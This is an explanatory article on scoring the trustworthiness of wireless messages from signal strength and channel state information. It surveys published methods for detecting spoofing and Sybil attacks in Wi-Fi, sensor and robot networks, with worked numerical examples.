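# Scoring the trustworthiness of wireless messages from signal strength and channel measurements

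## Background: what a radio signal reveals about its sender

Physical-layer authentication checks who sent a wireless message by measuring the radio signal that carried it. A receiver can measure how strong the signal was, which direction it came from, and how walls and furniture altered it on the way. All of these depend on where the transmitter is. The receiver uses the measurements either to classify the message as genuine or forged, or to score how far to trust it. Engineers have developed such methods for Wi-Fi networks, small connected devices such as sensors, and teams of robots that coordinate by radio.

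Suppose three robots share a room and one of them broadcasts under seven names, its own and six invented ones, each with a made-up position. A receiver that reads only the contents of the messages will count nine robots, because the sender fills in both the names and the positions. On Wi-Fi, the name is a MAC address, an identifier that the sender writes into every packet. *Fingerprints in the Ether* (Xiao, Greenstein and colleagues, 2009) points out that a single command on an ordinary computer can change it. But the malicious robot sends everything from one antenna, so its packets all reach the receiver from the same direction, by the same set of reflections and, unless it adjusts its power, at the same strength. A receiver that measures the signals therefore has grounds to attribute all seven names to one robot.

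False client positions can make a robot's route much longer. In *Guaranteeing Spoof-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks*, Gil, Kumar and colleagues (2015) gave a delivery quadrotor two real clients to serve while a malicious robot reported six false client positions. Visiting every reported position took an average flight of 41.78 metres, compared with 10.91 metres for a route that served only the real clients.

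### Spoofing, Sybil attacks and false data

Spoofing means sending a message under an identity that is not the sender's own. The attacker may impersonate an existing device or make up a new one. In a Sybil attack, one transmitter invents many identities to gain undue influence. Douceur named the attack in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which considered peer-to-peer networks. A system that stores copies of a file on several computers for safety is no safer if those computers are all the same machine.

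*The Sybil Attack in Sensor Networks* (Newsome, Shi and colleagues, 2004) works out the consequences for small radio devices that pool their measurements. One sensor with a wrong reading barely moves the average of a large group, but it can set the average if it reports under enough names. In a vote, the malicious robot in the example would lose two to one under its own name but win seven to two by using all its names. It could also spread its offences across those names, so that no single name is linked to enough of them for the other robots to exclude it.

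An impersonator's messages usually arrive over a different channel (the path from sender to receiver, with all its reflections) from the victim's, so the receiver checks whether messages sent under one name came over different channels. In a Sybil attack, one transmitter uses several invented identities, so the receiver checks whether messages sent under different names came over similar channels. Both checks can wrongly flag legitimate robots. A robot that has just moved can resemble an impersonator, and two robots parked side by side can resemble one robot with two names.

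Neither term covers a genuine robot that sends false data under its own name, perhaps because its sensor has failed or someone has taken over its software. Gil, Yemini and colleagues (2023) stress in *How Physicality Enables Trust* that authentication does not make a device trustworthy. Channel measurements have the same limit, since a robot that reports a false temperature will still pass if it uses its own name and is where it claims to be.

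### Why keys do not settle the matter

Cryptography is the usual way to prove identity. A robot uses a secret key to compute a tag for each message, and a receiver with the matching key checks the tag. Where this works, it is much stronger evidence than a power reading. However, its security depends on who distributes the keys and who ends up holding them.

Someone has to vouch that each key belongs to a separate device, since a malicious robot can easily generate seven keys. Douceur proved that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under assumptions of equal resources and tight coordination that no large system meets. In his first lemma, he shows that if a verifier tests identities by giving each one a resource-intensive task, an attacker with seven times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass as seven members.

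An authority that certifies keys removes this problem, but Gil and colleagues wrote in 2015 that keys are hard to maintain in robot teams because robots enter and leave during the work. *Detecting Colluding Sybil Attackers in Robotic Networks using Backscatters* (2020) raises the same objection to keys that the robots share in advance. For cheap connected devices, Zhang, Ardizzon and colleagues add in *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting For Wireless Security* (2025) that public-key calculations can require more power and computation than the devices have. That objection seems weaker for robots. Each ground robot in the 2015 trials carried a netbook, which can easily check signatures, so the difficulty there is mostly in distributing the keys.

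Keys stop attackers from inventing identities if an operator can load them before deployment. For one scheme with 200 keys on each sensor, Newsome and colleagues calculated that an attacker would have to compromise 400 sensors to have even a 5% chance of making up a usable identity. But an attacker who captures a single sensor gets its keys and can use them. Low-cost sensors tend to lack tamper-resistant hardware, and Parno (2005), in *Distributed Detection of Node Replication Attacks in Sensor Networks*, warned that an adversary could capture them, copy them and insert the copies into the network with little effort.

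Douceur's argument concerns a computer with no direct physical knowledge of the others. His model deliberately excludes direct links, because a physical link would itself identify a distinct machine. A radio signal, however, gives its receiver a little physical information about the sender. If someone uses a stolen key from across the room, the message arrives over a different channel from the owner's. If someone uses seven stolen keys on one antenna, all the messages arrive over the same channel. Xiao and colleagues therefore propose channel measurements as a complement to cryptography.

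### Received power

The simplest measurement is received signal strength (RSS), the power of the received signal, which gives one number per message and antenna. Many receivers already compute it for tasks such as power control, and the value that a radio chip reports is called RSSI. Engineers usually state RSS in dBm, decibels relative to one milliwatt, so 0 dBm is 1 mW and each increase of 10 dB multiplies the power by ten.

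Power falls with distance roughly according to the log-distance path-loss formula:

P_r = P_t − PL(d0) − 10 n log10(d/d0) + X

- P_r is the received power and P_t the transmitted power, both in dBm.
- PL(d0) is the loss in dB over a short reference distance d0, often 1 metre.
- d is the distance between sender and receiver.
- n, the path-loss exponent, sets how fast power falls beyond d0. In empty space n is 2, because the same power spreads over a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance. A reflection from the ground can raise it to 4 at long range, and on one floor of an office building it commonly lies between 1.6 and 3.5.
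- X is a random term in dB, zero on average, for the obstacles that happen to stand in the way. It often amounts to several dB.

For example, a robot might transmit at 15 dBm (about 32 mW) on the 2.4 GHz Wi-Fi band, with a loss of 40 dB over the first metre and n = 3. Without X, a receiver 10 metres away gets 15 − 40 − 30 = −55 dBm, or about three billionths of a watt. At 20 metres the loss grows by 30 × log10(2), about 9 dB, and the reading is −64 dBm. If the robot is 10 metres away but behind a cabinet that weakens the signal by 6 dB, the reading is −61 dBm, which the formula without X would convert to a distance of about 16 metres.

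If one robot 10 metres away sends messages under seven names, they all arrive near −55 dBm. This similarity is only weak evidence that they share a sender, partly because any other robot at that distance, behind similar obstacles, gives much the same reading. The bigger problem is that the sender chooses its transmit power, P_t. If the robot lowers its power to 0 dBm for one of the names, messages under that name arrive at −70 dBm and seem to come from 32 metres away. The power-scaling attackers in the 2015 trials by Gil and colleagues varied their power over almost exactly this range, from 1 to 31 mW.

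### Multipath and channel state information

A power reading combines a lot of detail into one number. Indoors, a signal reaches the receiver by several routes, one direct and others reflected off walls, floors and metal objects. This is called multipath. The copies add together at the antenna, reinforcing each other where their crests line up and cancelling where a crest meets a trough.

Tse and Viswanath's textbook chapter *The wireless channel* works through a simple case, with a receiver between a transmitter and one large wall. If the receiver moves a quarter of a wavelength towards the wall, the direct path grows by that distance and the reflected path shrinks by the same amount. The difference between the paths therefore changes by half a wavelength, which is enough to turn reinforcement into cancellation. At 2.4 GHz the wavelength is 12.5 centimetres, so a step of about 3 centimetres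 can take the signal from strong to faint. In the worked example above, the same step changes the path loss by only about 0.04 dB.

Signal strength varies with frequency in the same way. If the reflected route is 15 metres longer than the direct one, the echo arrives 50 nanoseconds late, and a 10 MHz change in frequency is enough to take the signal from a peak to a trough. An ordinary Wi-Fi channel is at least 20 MHz wide, so a single packet can contain both. A receiver that measures the signal at many frequencies therefore obtains a profile with its own peaks and troughs.

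Channel state information (CSI) is that profile in full. It consists of complex gains, which describe how the path from sender to receiver changes the signal's amplitude and phase at each frequency. Each packet contains a known sequence, and the receiver estimates the gains by dividing the received signal by that sequence at each frequency. Most Wi-Fi chips do not give users access to CSI, but Zhang and colleagues list the exceptions. The most widely used tool is probably the one for the Intel 5300 card, which reports the gains for 30 groups of frequencies.

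Xiao and colleagues cite a standard model in which reflections arrive evenly from all sides. In this model, the signals received from two transmitters stop resembling each other when the transmitters are roughly half a wavelength apart (6 centimetres at 2.4 GHz), and their channels can be treated as independent at one to two wavelengths (12 to 25 centimetres). An impersonator at the next desk would therefore have a different channel from the victim, and would find it hard to work out the victim's channel. But the model assumes dense reflections. In an open field with hardly any, two transmitters in the same direction from the receiver may have very similar channels even when they are metres apart.

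The wavelength also limits how long a measurement stays useful. A channel stays nearly unchanged for a period called the coherence time. In the two-path case, this is the time it takes to move a quarter wavelength, or c/(4fv), where c is the speed of light, f the frequency and v the speed of motion. The coherence time is 31 milliseconds for a robot moving at walking pace (1 metre per second) at 2.4 GHz, and 5 milliseconds for a car moving at 60 km/h on a 900 MHz phone band. People walking past a parked robot also change its channel. A difference of a few centimetres in position is enough to expose an impersonator, but it is also enough to make a legitimate robot's stored measurement out of date. A receiver can therefore compare a new message with an old one only if it heard from the sender very recently.

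A channel fingerprint is any channel measurement that a receiver uses to tell one transmitter location from another. A hardware fingerprint identifies the device itself, by the slight distortions that manufacturing flaws in its oscillator, mixer and amplifier leave in the signal. Every received signal contains both. Moving a robot to another room changes its channel fingerprint but not its hardware fingerprint, and replacing its radio without moving it changes only the hardware fingerprint.

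### Genuine or forged

Noise makes two measurements of the same channel differ slightly, so the receiver has to decide how much difference to tolerate. To detect impersonation, it first records the fingerprint of a sender known to be genuine, a step called enrolment. For each later message, it computes a distance between the new fingerprint and the recorded one, and it rejects the message if the distance exceeds a threshold. The receiver may still reject a genuine message (a false alarm) or accept a forged one (a missed detection). A stricter threshold reduces missed detections but causes more false alarms. To reduce both at once, the receiver needs better measurements, for instance from a stronger signal.

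Researchers commonly fix a tolerable false-alarm rate and measure the resulting rate of missed detections. Xiao and colleagues set the false-alarm rate at 1% in a simulation of an office building 120 metres long. With five frequency samples across 100 MHz and a transmit power of 100 mW, the receiver caught more than 95% of impersonators. They made the test harder by placing the senders in rooms at the far ends of the building, but it was much easier because nothing in the simulated building moved.

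Whether it is tolerable to reject 1% of genuine messages depends on how many messages are forged. Suppose a receiver handles 100,000 messages, 100 of them forged. If it catches 95% of forgeries, it rejects 95 forged messages and 999 genuine ones, so more than nine in ten rejections are mistakes. This is a reason to gather several messages before acting, or to give a doubtful sender less weight instead of shutting it out. Such weighting is one use of the confidence score between 0 and 1 that the 2015 robot system computes.

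A method's error rates depend on the chosen threshold, so researchers compare methods using a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve rather than a single pair of error rates. They vary the threshold over its whole range and plot the share of forgeries caught against the false-alarm rate at each setting. Rejecting nothing gives a point in the bottom left corner, rejecting everything gives one in the top right, and random guessing gives the diagonal between them. A good method's curve bends towards the top left corner, where the receiver catches every forgery and rejects no genuine message. If two methods' curves cross, the better method depends on how many false alarms the network can tolerate.

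## Comparing received signal strength between identities

A receiver can test for both attacks with signal strength alone. Messages under different names that arrive with very similar power suggest a Sybil attack, and messages under one name that arrive with two different power patterns suggest spoofing. A sender can defeat either test at a single receiver by adjusting its transmit power. Defeating a test at several receivers at once is much harder, because changing the transmit power shifts all their readings by the same number of decibels.

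### Why one receiver is not enough

In the earlier path-loss example, a robot 10 metres away transmits at 15 dBm and its signal arrives at −55 dBm. A malicious robot 5 metres away can produce the same reading by transmitting at 6 dBm, since its signal loses 61 dB on the way instead of 70. To choose that power, it needs a rough idea of both distances. A Sybil attack is easier, since any spread of transmit powers will make the fake identities' readings differ. *Unique ID based Trust Scheme for Improved IoV Wireless Sensor Network Security* (2024) raises this objection to PITrust, an earlier scheme that identifies attackers by their RSSI profiles, and predicts that its detection rate will drop sharply once attackers vary their power.

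### Power differences between receivers

Suppose two receivers, A and B, hear the same message. Subtracting one path-loss formula from the other gives:

P_A − P_B = 10 n log10(d_B/d_A) + X_A − X_B

Here P_A and P_B are the two readings, d_A and d_B are the sender's distances from the receivers, and X_A and X_B are the effects of obstacles on the two paths. The transmit power P_t appears in both readings, so it cancels. The result depends on the sender's location and the obstacles in the way, neither of which the sender can change in software. If A's chip always reads 3 dB too high, the error is the same for every identity, so it does not affect a comparison between identities.

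For a worked example, add a third receiver, C. The malicious robot is 10 metres from A, 20 from B and 5 from C. It uses 15 dBm for its own name and lower powers for two invented ones. A legitimate robot is 10 metres from A, 8 from B and 16 from C. With n = 3, a loss of 40 dB over the first metre and no obstacles, the readings are:

| Name | Transmit power (dBm) | At A (dBm) | At B (dBm) | At C (dBm) | A − B (dB) | A − C (dB) |
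|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious robot, own name | 15 | −55 | −64 | −46 | 9 | −9 |
| Invented name 1 | 8 | −62 | −71 | −53 | 9 | −9 |
| Invented name 2 | 0 | −70 | −79 | −61 | 9 | −9 |
| Legitimate robot | 15 | −55 | −52 | −61 | −3 | 6 |

Using receiver A alone, we would mistake the malicious robot for several robots, because its signals arrive at three different powers. We would also confuse the legitimate robot with the malicious one, because the legitimate robot's signal arrives at exactly the same power as the one sent under the malicious robot's own name. The differences in the last two columns group the names correctly.

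Real readings contain noise, so a detector needs to measure how far the difference between two sets of readings is from constant. Liu, Bild and colleagues (2014), in *The Mason Test*, subtract one set from the other, remove the average, and take the length of the remaining vector as the distance. The readings for the malicious robot's own name and invented name 2 differ by 15 dB at every receiver, so their distance is zero. If noise changed one of those differences to 13 dB, the distance would be 1.6 dB. The differences between the malicious robot and the legitimate one are 0, −12 and 15 dB. Subtracting their average of 1 dB leaves −1, −13 and 14 dB, which gives a distance of 19 dB. Liu and colleagues treat two names as one transmitter if the distance is below 3.6 dB with three receivers, or 1.2 dB with four.

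Demirbas and Song proposed an RSSI-based Sybil detector for sensor networks in 2006. Liu and colleagues cite that work and the channel measurements of Xiao and colleagues to state that a good threshold can detect at least 99.9% of Sybil identities while accepting at least 95% of genuine ones. Both earlier methods assumed that receivers report their readings truthfully.

### Catching impersonators with fixed monitors

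Faria and Cheriton, also in 2006, used power differences to detect spoofing on Wi-Fi networks. They called the set of readings from several receivers a signalprint. Sheng, Tan and colleagues describe the method in *Detecting 802.11 MAC Layer Spoofing Using Received Signal Strength*. Each receiver takes the median power of the packets sent under one MAC address, and the system expresses every median relative to the strongest one. If two signalprints differ by 10 dB or more at any receiver, the system attributes them to two transmitters. In the worked example, B's reading is 18 dB below the strongest for the malicious robot but is the strongest for the legitimate one, so the method would separate them. Faria and Cheriton detected more than 95% of attacks in their own building, but that result is hard to judge because they did not report a false-alarm rate.

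In 2008, Sheng and colleagues found that the power a monitor received from a stationary transmitter often clustered around two values instead of the one they expected. They had installed 20 monitors in a three-floor university building. In half an hour of packets from one access point, the two peaks were about 6 dB apart. The cause was antenna diversity, a common feature in which a Wi-Fi device switches between two antennas to get a better signal. When the researchers turned the feature off on a test laptop, the second peak disappeared. Switching antennas changed the average power by more than 5 dB in over 20% of cases and by more than 10 dB in about 4%. A detector designed around one peak per transmitter can therefore misclassify a legitimate device with two antennas as two devices.

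They solved this by recording both peaks during enrolment. For each pair of transmitter and monitor, they fitted a Gaussian mixture model, here the weighted sum of two bell curves. One profile put 55% of packets around −89.2 dBm and 45% around −83.7 dBm. To test new packets, the monitor computes how probable each reading is under the profile and averages the logarithms of these probabilities. For genuine packets, this average should be close to the negative of the profile's entropy (a measure of its spread). The system raises an alarm if the average falls too far below that value.

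The researchers tested this with a laptop at 91 locations about 2 metres apart. They mixed packets recorded at one location with packets from another to simulate an attacker at the second impersonating a device at the first. When forged packets made up at least 10% of the total, a single monitor detected 73.4% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 3%. Averaging the scores of all 20 monitors raised this to 89.6%. The best method, which combined the monitors' readings packet by packet and accounted for which monitors had missed each packet, detected 97.8%.

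Even with 20 monitors, attackers near the victim were harder to detect. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best method detected 99.9% of attackers more than 10 metres from the victim but only 84.3% of those within 3 metres. At the same false-alarm rate, it detected fewer than half of the attacks when only 1% of packets were forged.

An impersonator that adjusts its power gains little against several monitors. Suppose the malicious robot in the worked example impersonates the legitimate one. At 15 dBm, its signal matches the victim's at A but is 12 dB too weak at B and 15 dB too strong at C. Raising its power by 12 dB would correct the signal at B but make it 12 dB too strong at A and 27 dB too strong at C. Sheng and colleagues make the same argument in general terms, though they did not test attackers who vary their power. They also took each location's test packets right after its enrolment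 packets, so the experiment does not show how long a profile stays valid. Some office networks adjust the power of their access points automatically, and each adjustment would require a new profile.

Clustering can remove the need for enrolment. A K-means algorithm splits the packets sent under one name into two groups, placing each packet in the group whose average readings are closest to its own. If a single transmitter sent all the packets, the two averages should be close together, so a large gap suggests an impersonator. One such detector caught 99.2% of attacks at a 3.5% false-alarm rate on partly synthetic Wi-Fi data, but it performed poorly when Sheng and colleagues ran it on their own recordings, because packets from a device with two antennas also form two groups. In the same comparison, with seven monitors and half of the packets forged, signalprints caught just over 70% of attacks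 at a 1% false-alarm rate, and the Gaussian mixture method caught 98%. Yang, Chen, Trappe and Cheng (2013) later used clustering to count and locate several attackers.

### The Mason test: observers that may lie

All these systems rely on receivers owned by the network's operator. A group of phones or robots without fixed equipment can only ask its own members for readings. Some members may lie, and the invented identities can also send in reports. Liu and colleagues designed the Mason test for this situation. Each device decides for itself which neighbours to accept, and initially trusts only its own readings.

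The test assumes that attackers use ordinary hardware. They may work together and change their power for every packet, but they cannot steer a beam or jump between positions within milliseconds. It has four steps:

1. One device, the initiator, broadcasts a request, and every stationary neighbour replies with its identity. The initiator acknowledges each reply, and neighbours repeat any reply that it missed. If the channel has not fallen silent after about 15 seconds, an attacker may be jamming honest replies, so the test stops. It also stops if too many identities reply (the limit in the experiments was 400).
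2. Each identity contributes a random number, and together these numbers determine a random order that no participant controls. The initiator calls on the identities in that order, about 14 times each. An identity must broadcast a signed probe within about 10 milliseconds of its call, and all the others record the probe's RSSI.
3. Every identity broadcasts a hash of its readings, a short code that commits it to them without revealing them. It then broadcasts the readings themselves, and the other devices discard any that do not match the code. An attacker therefore cannot wait for the honest reports and tailor its own to fit.
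4. Each device rejects any identity whose probes varied too much in power at its own antenna (a standard deviation above 2.5 dB). It then chooses a set of observers and compares the signalprints of the remaining identities.

The repeated probes are meant to catch attackers who move. Someone carrying a phone around a room could send messages under each name from a different spot to give each a different signalprint. But the probes come in random order, so the attacker would have to return to each spot within milliseconds, to within about 6 centimetres and 3 degrees of orientation. Otherwise, the readings for each name would vary from probe to probe.

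Lying observers are the harder problem. Liu and colleagues' solution relies on the fact that a liar can more easily make two invented names look like separate devices than make two honest devices look like one. Two names count as one transmitter only if every observer, including the device running the comparison, reports the same power difference between them. A liar can make two invented names look separate by reporting random values, which almost certainly do not match the other reports. To make two honest devices look like one, it has to report the difference that the judging device measured and kept secret. That difference is hard to guess because RSSI varies widely, even at a fixed distance. When eleven graduate students used test phones in two offices for fifteen hours, the RSSI between a given pair of phones at a fixed distance had a standard deviation of 7.3 dB.

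Different sets of observers may lead to different verdicts, so the device needs a rule for choosing one. Trying every set would take too long, since ten identities form more than a thousand sets. Instead, the device starts one set for each identity, containing that identity and the device itself. It then adds observers at random from the identities classified as genuine using the current set, until the set has four observers. If enough participants are honest, at least one of these sets will very probably contain no liars.

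The simplest rule, the maximum Sybil policy, chooses the verdict with the most accused names. Suppose there are ten honest devices and six invented names. Ignoring noise, a truthful set of observers accuses six names. A lying set that clears two of the invented names accuses only four of them, so it must also accuse at least two honest devices to be chosen. In general, the number of invented names accepted cannot exceed the number of honest devices wrongly rejected, and the asymmetry between lies keeps that number small.

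The view consistency policy relies on honest observers agreeing with each other, apart from noise, and liars tending to contradict them. For each candidate verdict, the device takes the identities that are genuine under that verdict and checks whether their readings lead to the same verdict. It excludes those whose readings do not, and chooses the verdict that requires the fewest exclusions. This can identify the true verdict only if honest devices outnumber lying physical devices.

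Liu and colleagues calculated how well both policies would work against an attacker who guesses as well as possible. Under the maximum Sybil policy, invented names make up 5% to 20% of accepted names when there are more than ten honest devices, and 20% to 50% when there are fewer than ten. Under the consistency policy, the share falls below one in a million if honest devices outnumber the attacker's physical devices by at least 1.6 to 1. Below a ratio of about 1.2 to 1, the maximum Sybil policy works better.

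The test was also tried on HTC Magic phones, with eleven participants in each setting and one attacker who invented between 4 and 160 identities.

| Setting | Invented identities rejected | Honest devices accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First office | 99.6% | 96.5% |
| Second office | 100.0% | 87.7% |
| Crowded cafeteria | 91.4% | 86.6% |
| Outdoor courtyard | 95.9% | 61.1% |

Few honest devices failed for resembling each other, and all of those failures were in the first office. In the cafeteria and the courtyard, every wrongly rejected device had failed the movement check. The courtyard was cold, and the participants kept moving to stay warm.

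Liu and colleagues consider these rates sufficient for systems that need an honest majority, though that seems doubtful for the cafeteria. If the average rate there held for the largest attack, about 14 of the 160 invented names would get through, more than the number of participants. At the first office's rate, fewer than one would. The test also needs truthful readings from at least three neighbours and is easily defeated without them. Collecting the readings takes 10 to 90 seconds, so the researchers suggest running the test once or twice an hour.

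False reports are also a problem when a network uses signal strength to locate a device. *Voting Scheme to Strengthen Localization Security in Randomly Deployed Wireless Sensor Networks* (2025) tries to identify fixed stations that report false readings. In an experiment where two malicious stations coordinated their false readings, detection rates were lower than in simulations.

### What power readings cannot resolve

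Comparing signal strength between receivers cannot always distinguish two sender positions. Without obstacles, the difference in signal strength between two receivers depends only on the ratio of the sender's distances from them, and all the points with a given ratio lie on a circle (or a straight line if the distances are equal). Two honest robots on the same circle therefore look like one sender. A third receiver narrows the possible positions to at most two points, but noise expands those points into regions.

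The receivers also have to be far apart. If a robot carries two of them 2 metres apart and the sender is 50 metres away, the two distances differ by at most 4%. With n = 3, the received power then differs by at most about half a decibel. The monitors used by Sheng and colleagues reported power in whole decibels, so distant senders in different directions could give such a robot identical readings. Rounding alone can change the difference between two receivers by up to 1 dB, which is close to the Mason test's threshold of 1.2 dB for four observers.

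Shadowing, the loss of power behind obstacles, can help or hurt the comparison. A cabinet that stays in place makes positions easier to tell apart because it weakens the signals from only some of them. But people walking past change the readings, and so does turning the sender, because antennas do not radiate equally in all directions. Interference may also matter. The driver software on Sheng and colleagues' monitors reported a form of signal-to-noise ratio as RSSI, so nearby noise could lower the reading even if the signal stayed the same.

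These problems are worse for moving robots. *Detecting Colluding Sybil Attackers in Robotic Networks using Backscatters* argues that RSSI methods need several cooperating receivers or antennas, as well as senders that hardly move. Some recent Sybil detectors for vehicles do not use signal strength. *Sybil-TraceGuard* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RSSI as sensitive to environmental interference and instead looks for inconsistencies in the positions and speeds that vehicles report. *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (Khan, Utsho and Jahan, 2026) compares GPS tracks that roadside units have checked, and reports detecting 99% of Sybil vehicles in areas with little traffic.

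## Testing whether a message came through the same channel

Channel state information gives a single receiver dozens of numbers per message, so the receiver can check a sender without help from others. It records a reference channel for the sender at enrolment, then estimates the channel of each new message and checks whether its distance from the reference is within a threshold.

The procedure fails if an attacker supplies the reference. Zhang and colleagues mention two safeguards. The receiver can record the reference when no attacker could be transmitting, or it can check the first message with a shared secret. The secret authenticates only that first message, and the receiver links later messages to it by comparing channel measurements.

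### The likelihood ratio test and the one-sided test

Let x be the set of numbers that the receiver measures for a message. If the receiver knows how probable x is for a genuine message and for a forged one, it can compute the likelihood ratio

Λ(x) = p(x | genuine) / p(x | forged)

and accept the message if Λ exceeds a threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson theorem, no other test misses fewer forgeries at the same false-alarm rate.

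The denominator, p(x | forged), is hard to estimate because it depends on where the attacker stands and how it transmits, and the attacker can change both. A receiver can record plenty of genuine messages, so the one-sided test leaves out the denominator and accepts a message if p(x | genuine) is high enough.

Suppose a receiver tests a single power reading from each message. Genuine messages average −55 dBm with a standard deviation of 2 dB, and the receiver expects an attacker's messages to average −49 dBm with the same spread. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the likelihood ratio test rejects readings above −51.7 dBm and misses 9% of forgeries. The one-sided test, which doesn't use the attacker's expected power, rejects readings more than 3.9 dB from −55 dBm in either direction and misses 15%. But if the attacker's messages average −61 dBm instead, the likelihood ratio test misses practically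 all of them, while the one-sided test still misses 15%.

Using the one-sided test also amounts to assuming that an attacker's measurements are equally likely to fall anywhere in the possible range. *Learning The Likelihood Test With One-Class Classifiers for Physical Layer Authentication* (Ardizzon and Tomasin, 2022) shows that the test is equivalent to a likelihood ratio test against such an attacker. The denominator of the ratio is then a constant, which only shifts the threshold.

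With Gaussian noise, the one-sided test becomes a distance. If each number in x equals the corresponding number in the reference r plus independent noise of variance σ², then

log p(x | genuine) = constant − ‖x − r‖² / (2σ²)

where ‖x − r‖² is the sum of the squared differences. A high probability therefore means a short distance, and the receiver can put its threshold on either. If some of the numbers are noisier than others, or if their errors are correlated, the receiver has to weight the differences accordingly.

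### A worked example with three subcarriers

Wi-Fi divides its channel into narrow frequency bands called subcarriers, and CSI has one complex gain for each. Comparing these gains directly does not work, because the phase of the receiver's oscillator can change between messages. This shifts the phases of all the gains by the same unknown angle, even if the sender and its surroundings stay still.

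In *Fingerprints in the Ether*, Xiao and colleagues solve this by searching for the angle that makes the two channels most alike. They compute

L = min over φ of (1/σ²) Σ |H_new,m − H_ref,m e^{jφ}|²

- H_new,m and H_ref,m are the new and reference gains on subcarrier m.
- φ is the common angle, and multiplying by e^{jφ} turns the reference by that angle.
- σ² is the noise power in one estimated gain.

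The receiver can calculate the best angle directly, without trying every angle. For each subcarrier, it forms a vector whose angle is the phase difference and whose length is the product of the two amplitudes. It then adds the vectors, and the angle of the sum is the best angle.

Suppose the noise power is 0.01 and the receiver measures these gains:

| Subcarrier | Reference | Message 1 | Message 2 |
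|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 at 0° | 1.1 at 90° | 0.8 at 90° |
| 2 | 0.5 at 90° | 0.4 at 180° | 0.8 at 90° |
| 3 | 0.8 at 180° | 0.8 at 270° | 0.5 at 180° |

Every phase in message 1 is 90° ahead of the reference. Without a correction, the squared differences add up to 3.9, and dividing by the noise power gives an L of 390. After turning the reference by 90°, only the amplitude differences of 0.1, 0.1 and 0 remain, so L is 2. In message 2, the phases are ahead by 90°, 0° and 0°, so no single angle aligns all three. Turning the reference by 45° gives the lowest L, about 116.

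For genuine messages, L approximately follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom per subcarrier. This is the distribution of a sum of squared standard Gaussian variables, with two variables for each subcarrier. The receiver can therefore calculate its threshold without having seen an attack. With three subcarriers and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is 16.8, so the receiver accepts message 1 and rejects message 2.

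Turning the phases does not correct every harmless change. If the genuine sender halved its amplitude, L would rise to about 47 even without noise, and the receiver would reject the message. Turning the phases also does not fully correct small timing errors, because they shift the phase by an amount that grows with frequency.

### Error rates in a simulated building

Xiao and colleagues evaluated this test and two extensions on the same office floor, using WiSE, a ray-tracing program from Bell Laboratories. The program uses a three-dimensional plan of the building and the properties of its materials to calculate the signal paths between any two points. In the first study, the researchers placed the genuine sender and the attacker on a grid with points 20 centimetres apart, in four rooms with 150 to 713 points each. They calculated the missed-detection rate for every pair of points in each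 room, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The earlier figure, that more than 95% of impersonators were caught, comes from this study. Raising the transmit power improved the results most, because it made the channel estimates less noisy. Using more than about five frequencies helped little, and in most cases widening the band beyond 100 to 200 MHz also helped little.

The channel in that study never changed. *Using the Physical Layer for Wireless Authentication in Time-Variant Channels* (Xiao, Greenstein and colleagues, 2009) kept the sender and receiver still but let their surroundings vary, as when people walk about or doors open. It modelled each gain as the sum of a fixed average, a random varying part and noise. The varying part had a correlation of 0.9 between one measurement and the next. It also correlates the errors on neighbouring frequencies, so the researchers weighted the distance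 by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes how the errors vary together.

With ten frequencies across 10 MHz, most average missed-detection rates in the room farthest from the receiver were below 1%, again at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Variation in the channel could also make attackers easier to catch. At 100 mW, the missed-detection rate fell from about 1% to 0.001% as the varying part grew from a hundredth of the channel's typical amplitude to the same size. This happens because the genuine sender's varying part changes little between consecutive messages, while the attacker's is unrelated to the genuine sender's. In the model, the varying parts contribute ten times as much to the squared difference for an attacker as for the genuine sender.

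This benefit depends on the receiver measuring again before the varying part has changed much, and on the variation differing between the two senders' positions. When the researchers assumed that the variation was identical at both positions, the test needed about half a watt to perform as well. To calculate the weights and the threshold, the receiver also needs to know how the channel varies. Without that knowledge, it can use the unweighted distance, but this requires more power or misses more forgeries. The researchers left open how to set the threshold in that case.

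Extra antennas give the receiver more gains to compare, one for each pair of transmitting and receiving antennas at each frequency. In *MIMO-Assisted Channel-Based Authentication in Wireless Networks*, Xiao, Greenstein and colleagues (2009) tested all 81,810 pairs of 405 positions on the same floor. With one frequency and 1 mW of power, going from one antenna at each end to two reduced the average missed-detection rate from 9% to 1%. The improvement was smaller with ten frequencies because a single antenna already did well.

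Adding receiving antennas always helped, but adding transmitting antennas only sometimes did, because the sender has to divide its power between them, which makes each gain noisier. With three frequencies, adding transmitting antennas reduced missed detections if the receiver had one antenna and increased them if it had more.

All three sets of error rates are averages over calculated channels, with the noise level known. Measurements are a useful check because an average can hide a few positions where the attacker nearly always succeeds, and a real building may vary in ways that the model leaves out. For *Robust location distinction using temporal link signatures*, Patwari and Kasera (2007) recorded more than 9,000 channels at different locations and times. Their link signature is the channel's impulse response, which describes how strongly the signal arrives at each delay. It is the same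 kind of information as CSI, arranged by delay instead of frequency. They found that link signatures detected more changes of location than existing methods, with fewer false alarms. A single receiver or several working together can make the comparison.

### Learning the test from recorded messages

The tests described so far require a formula for how genuine measurements vary. A learned classifier replaces the formula with a model, such as a neural network, that engineers fit to recorded measurements. They can train it on genuine and forged messages, on genuine messages and artificial attacks, or on genuine messages alone.

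Training on both classes can reproduce the likelihood ratio test. Brighente, Formaggio and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Learning For In-Region Location Verification In Wireless Networks*, studied access points that check whether a device is inside an authorised area. They proved that if a neural network is large enough, has unlimited training data and reaches the lowest possible training error, then putting a threshold on its output gives the same decisions as the likelihood ratio test. When trained to minimise squared error, the network approximates

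g(x) = P(genuine | x) − P(forged | x)

By Bayes' rule, g(x) exceeds a threshold λ exactly when

Λ(x) > (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) × P(forged)/P(genuine)

where the last two probabilities are the shares of each class in the training data. Changing these shares moves the threshold but does not change the order in which the network ranks messages.

In the simplest simulation, which had one access point and an area 10 metres in radius, a neural network with two hidden layers of five neurons each matched the exact test after training on 100,000 points. Another simulation modelled a street crossing where obstacles made an exact formula unavailable. The likelihood ratio test there used probability distributions estimated from 4.46 million points. A neural network and a support vector machine, another kind of classifier, did better than this test with only 1,000 training points.

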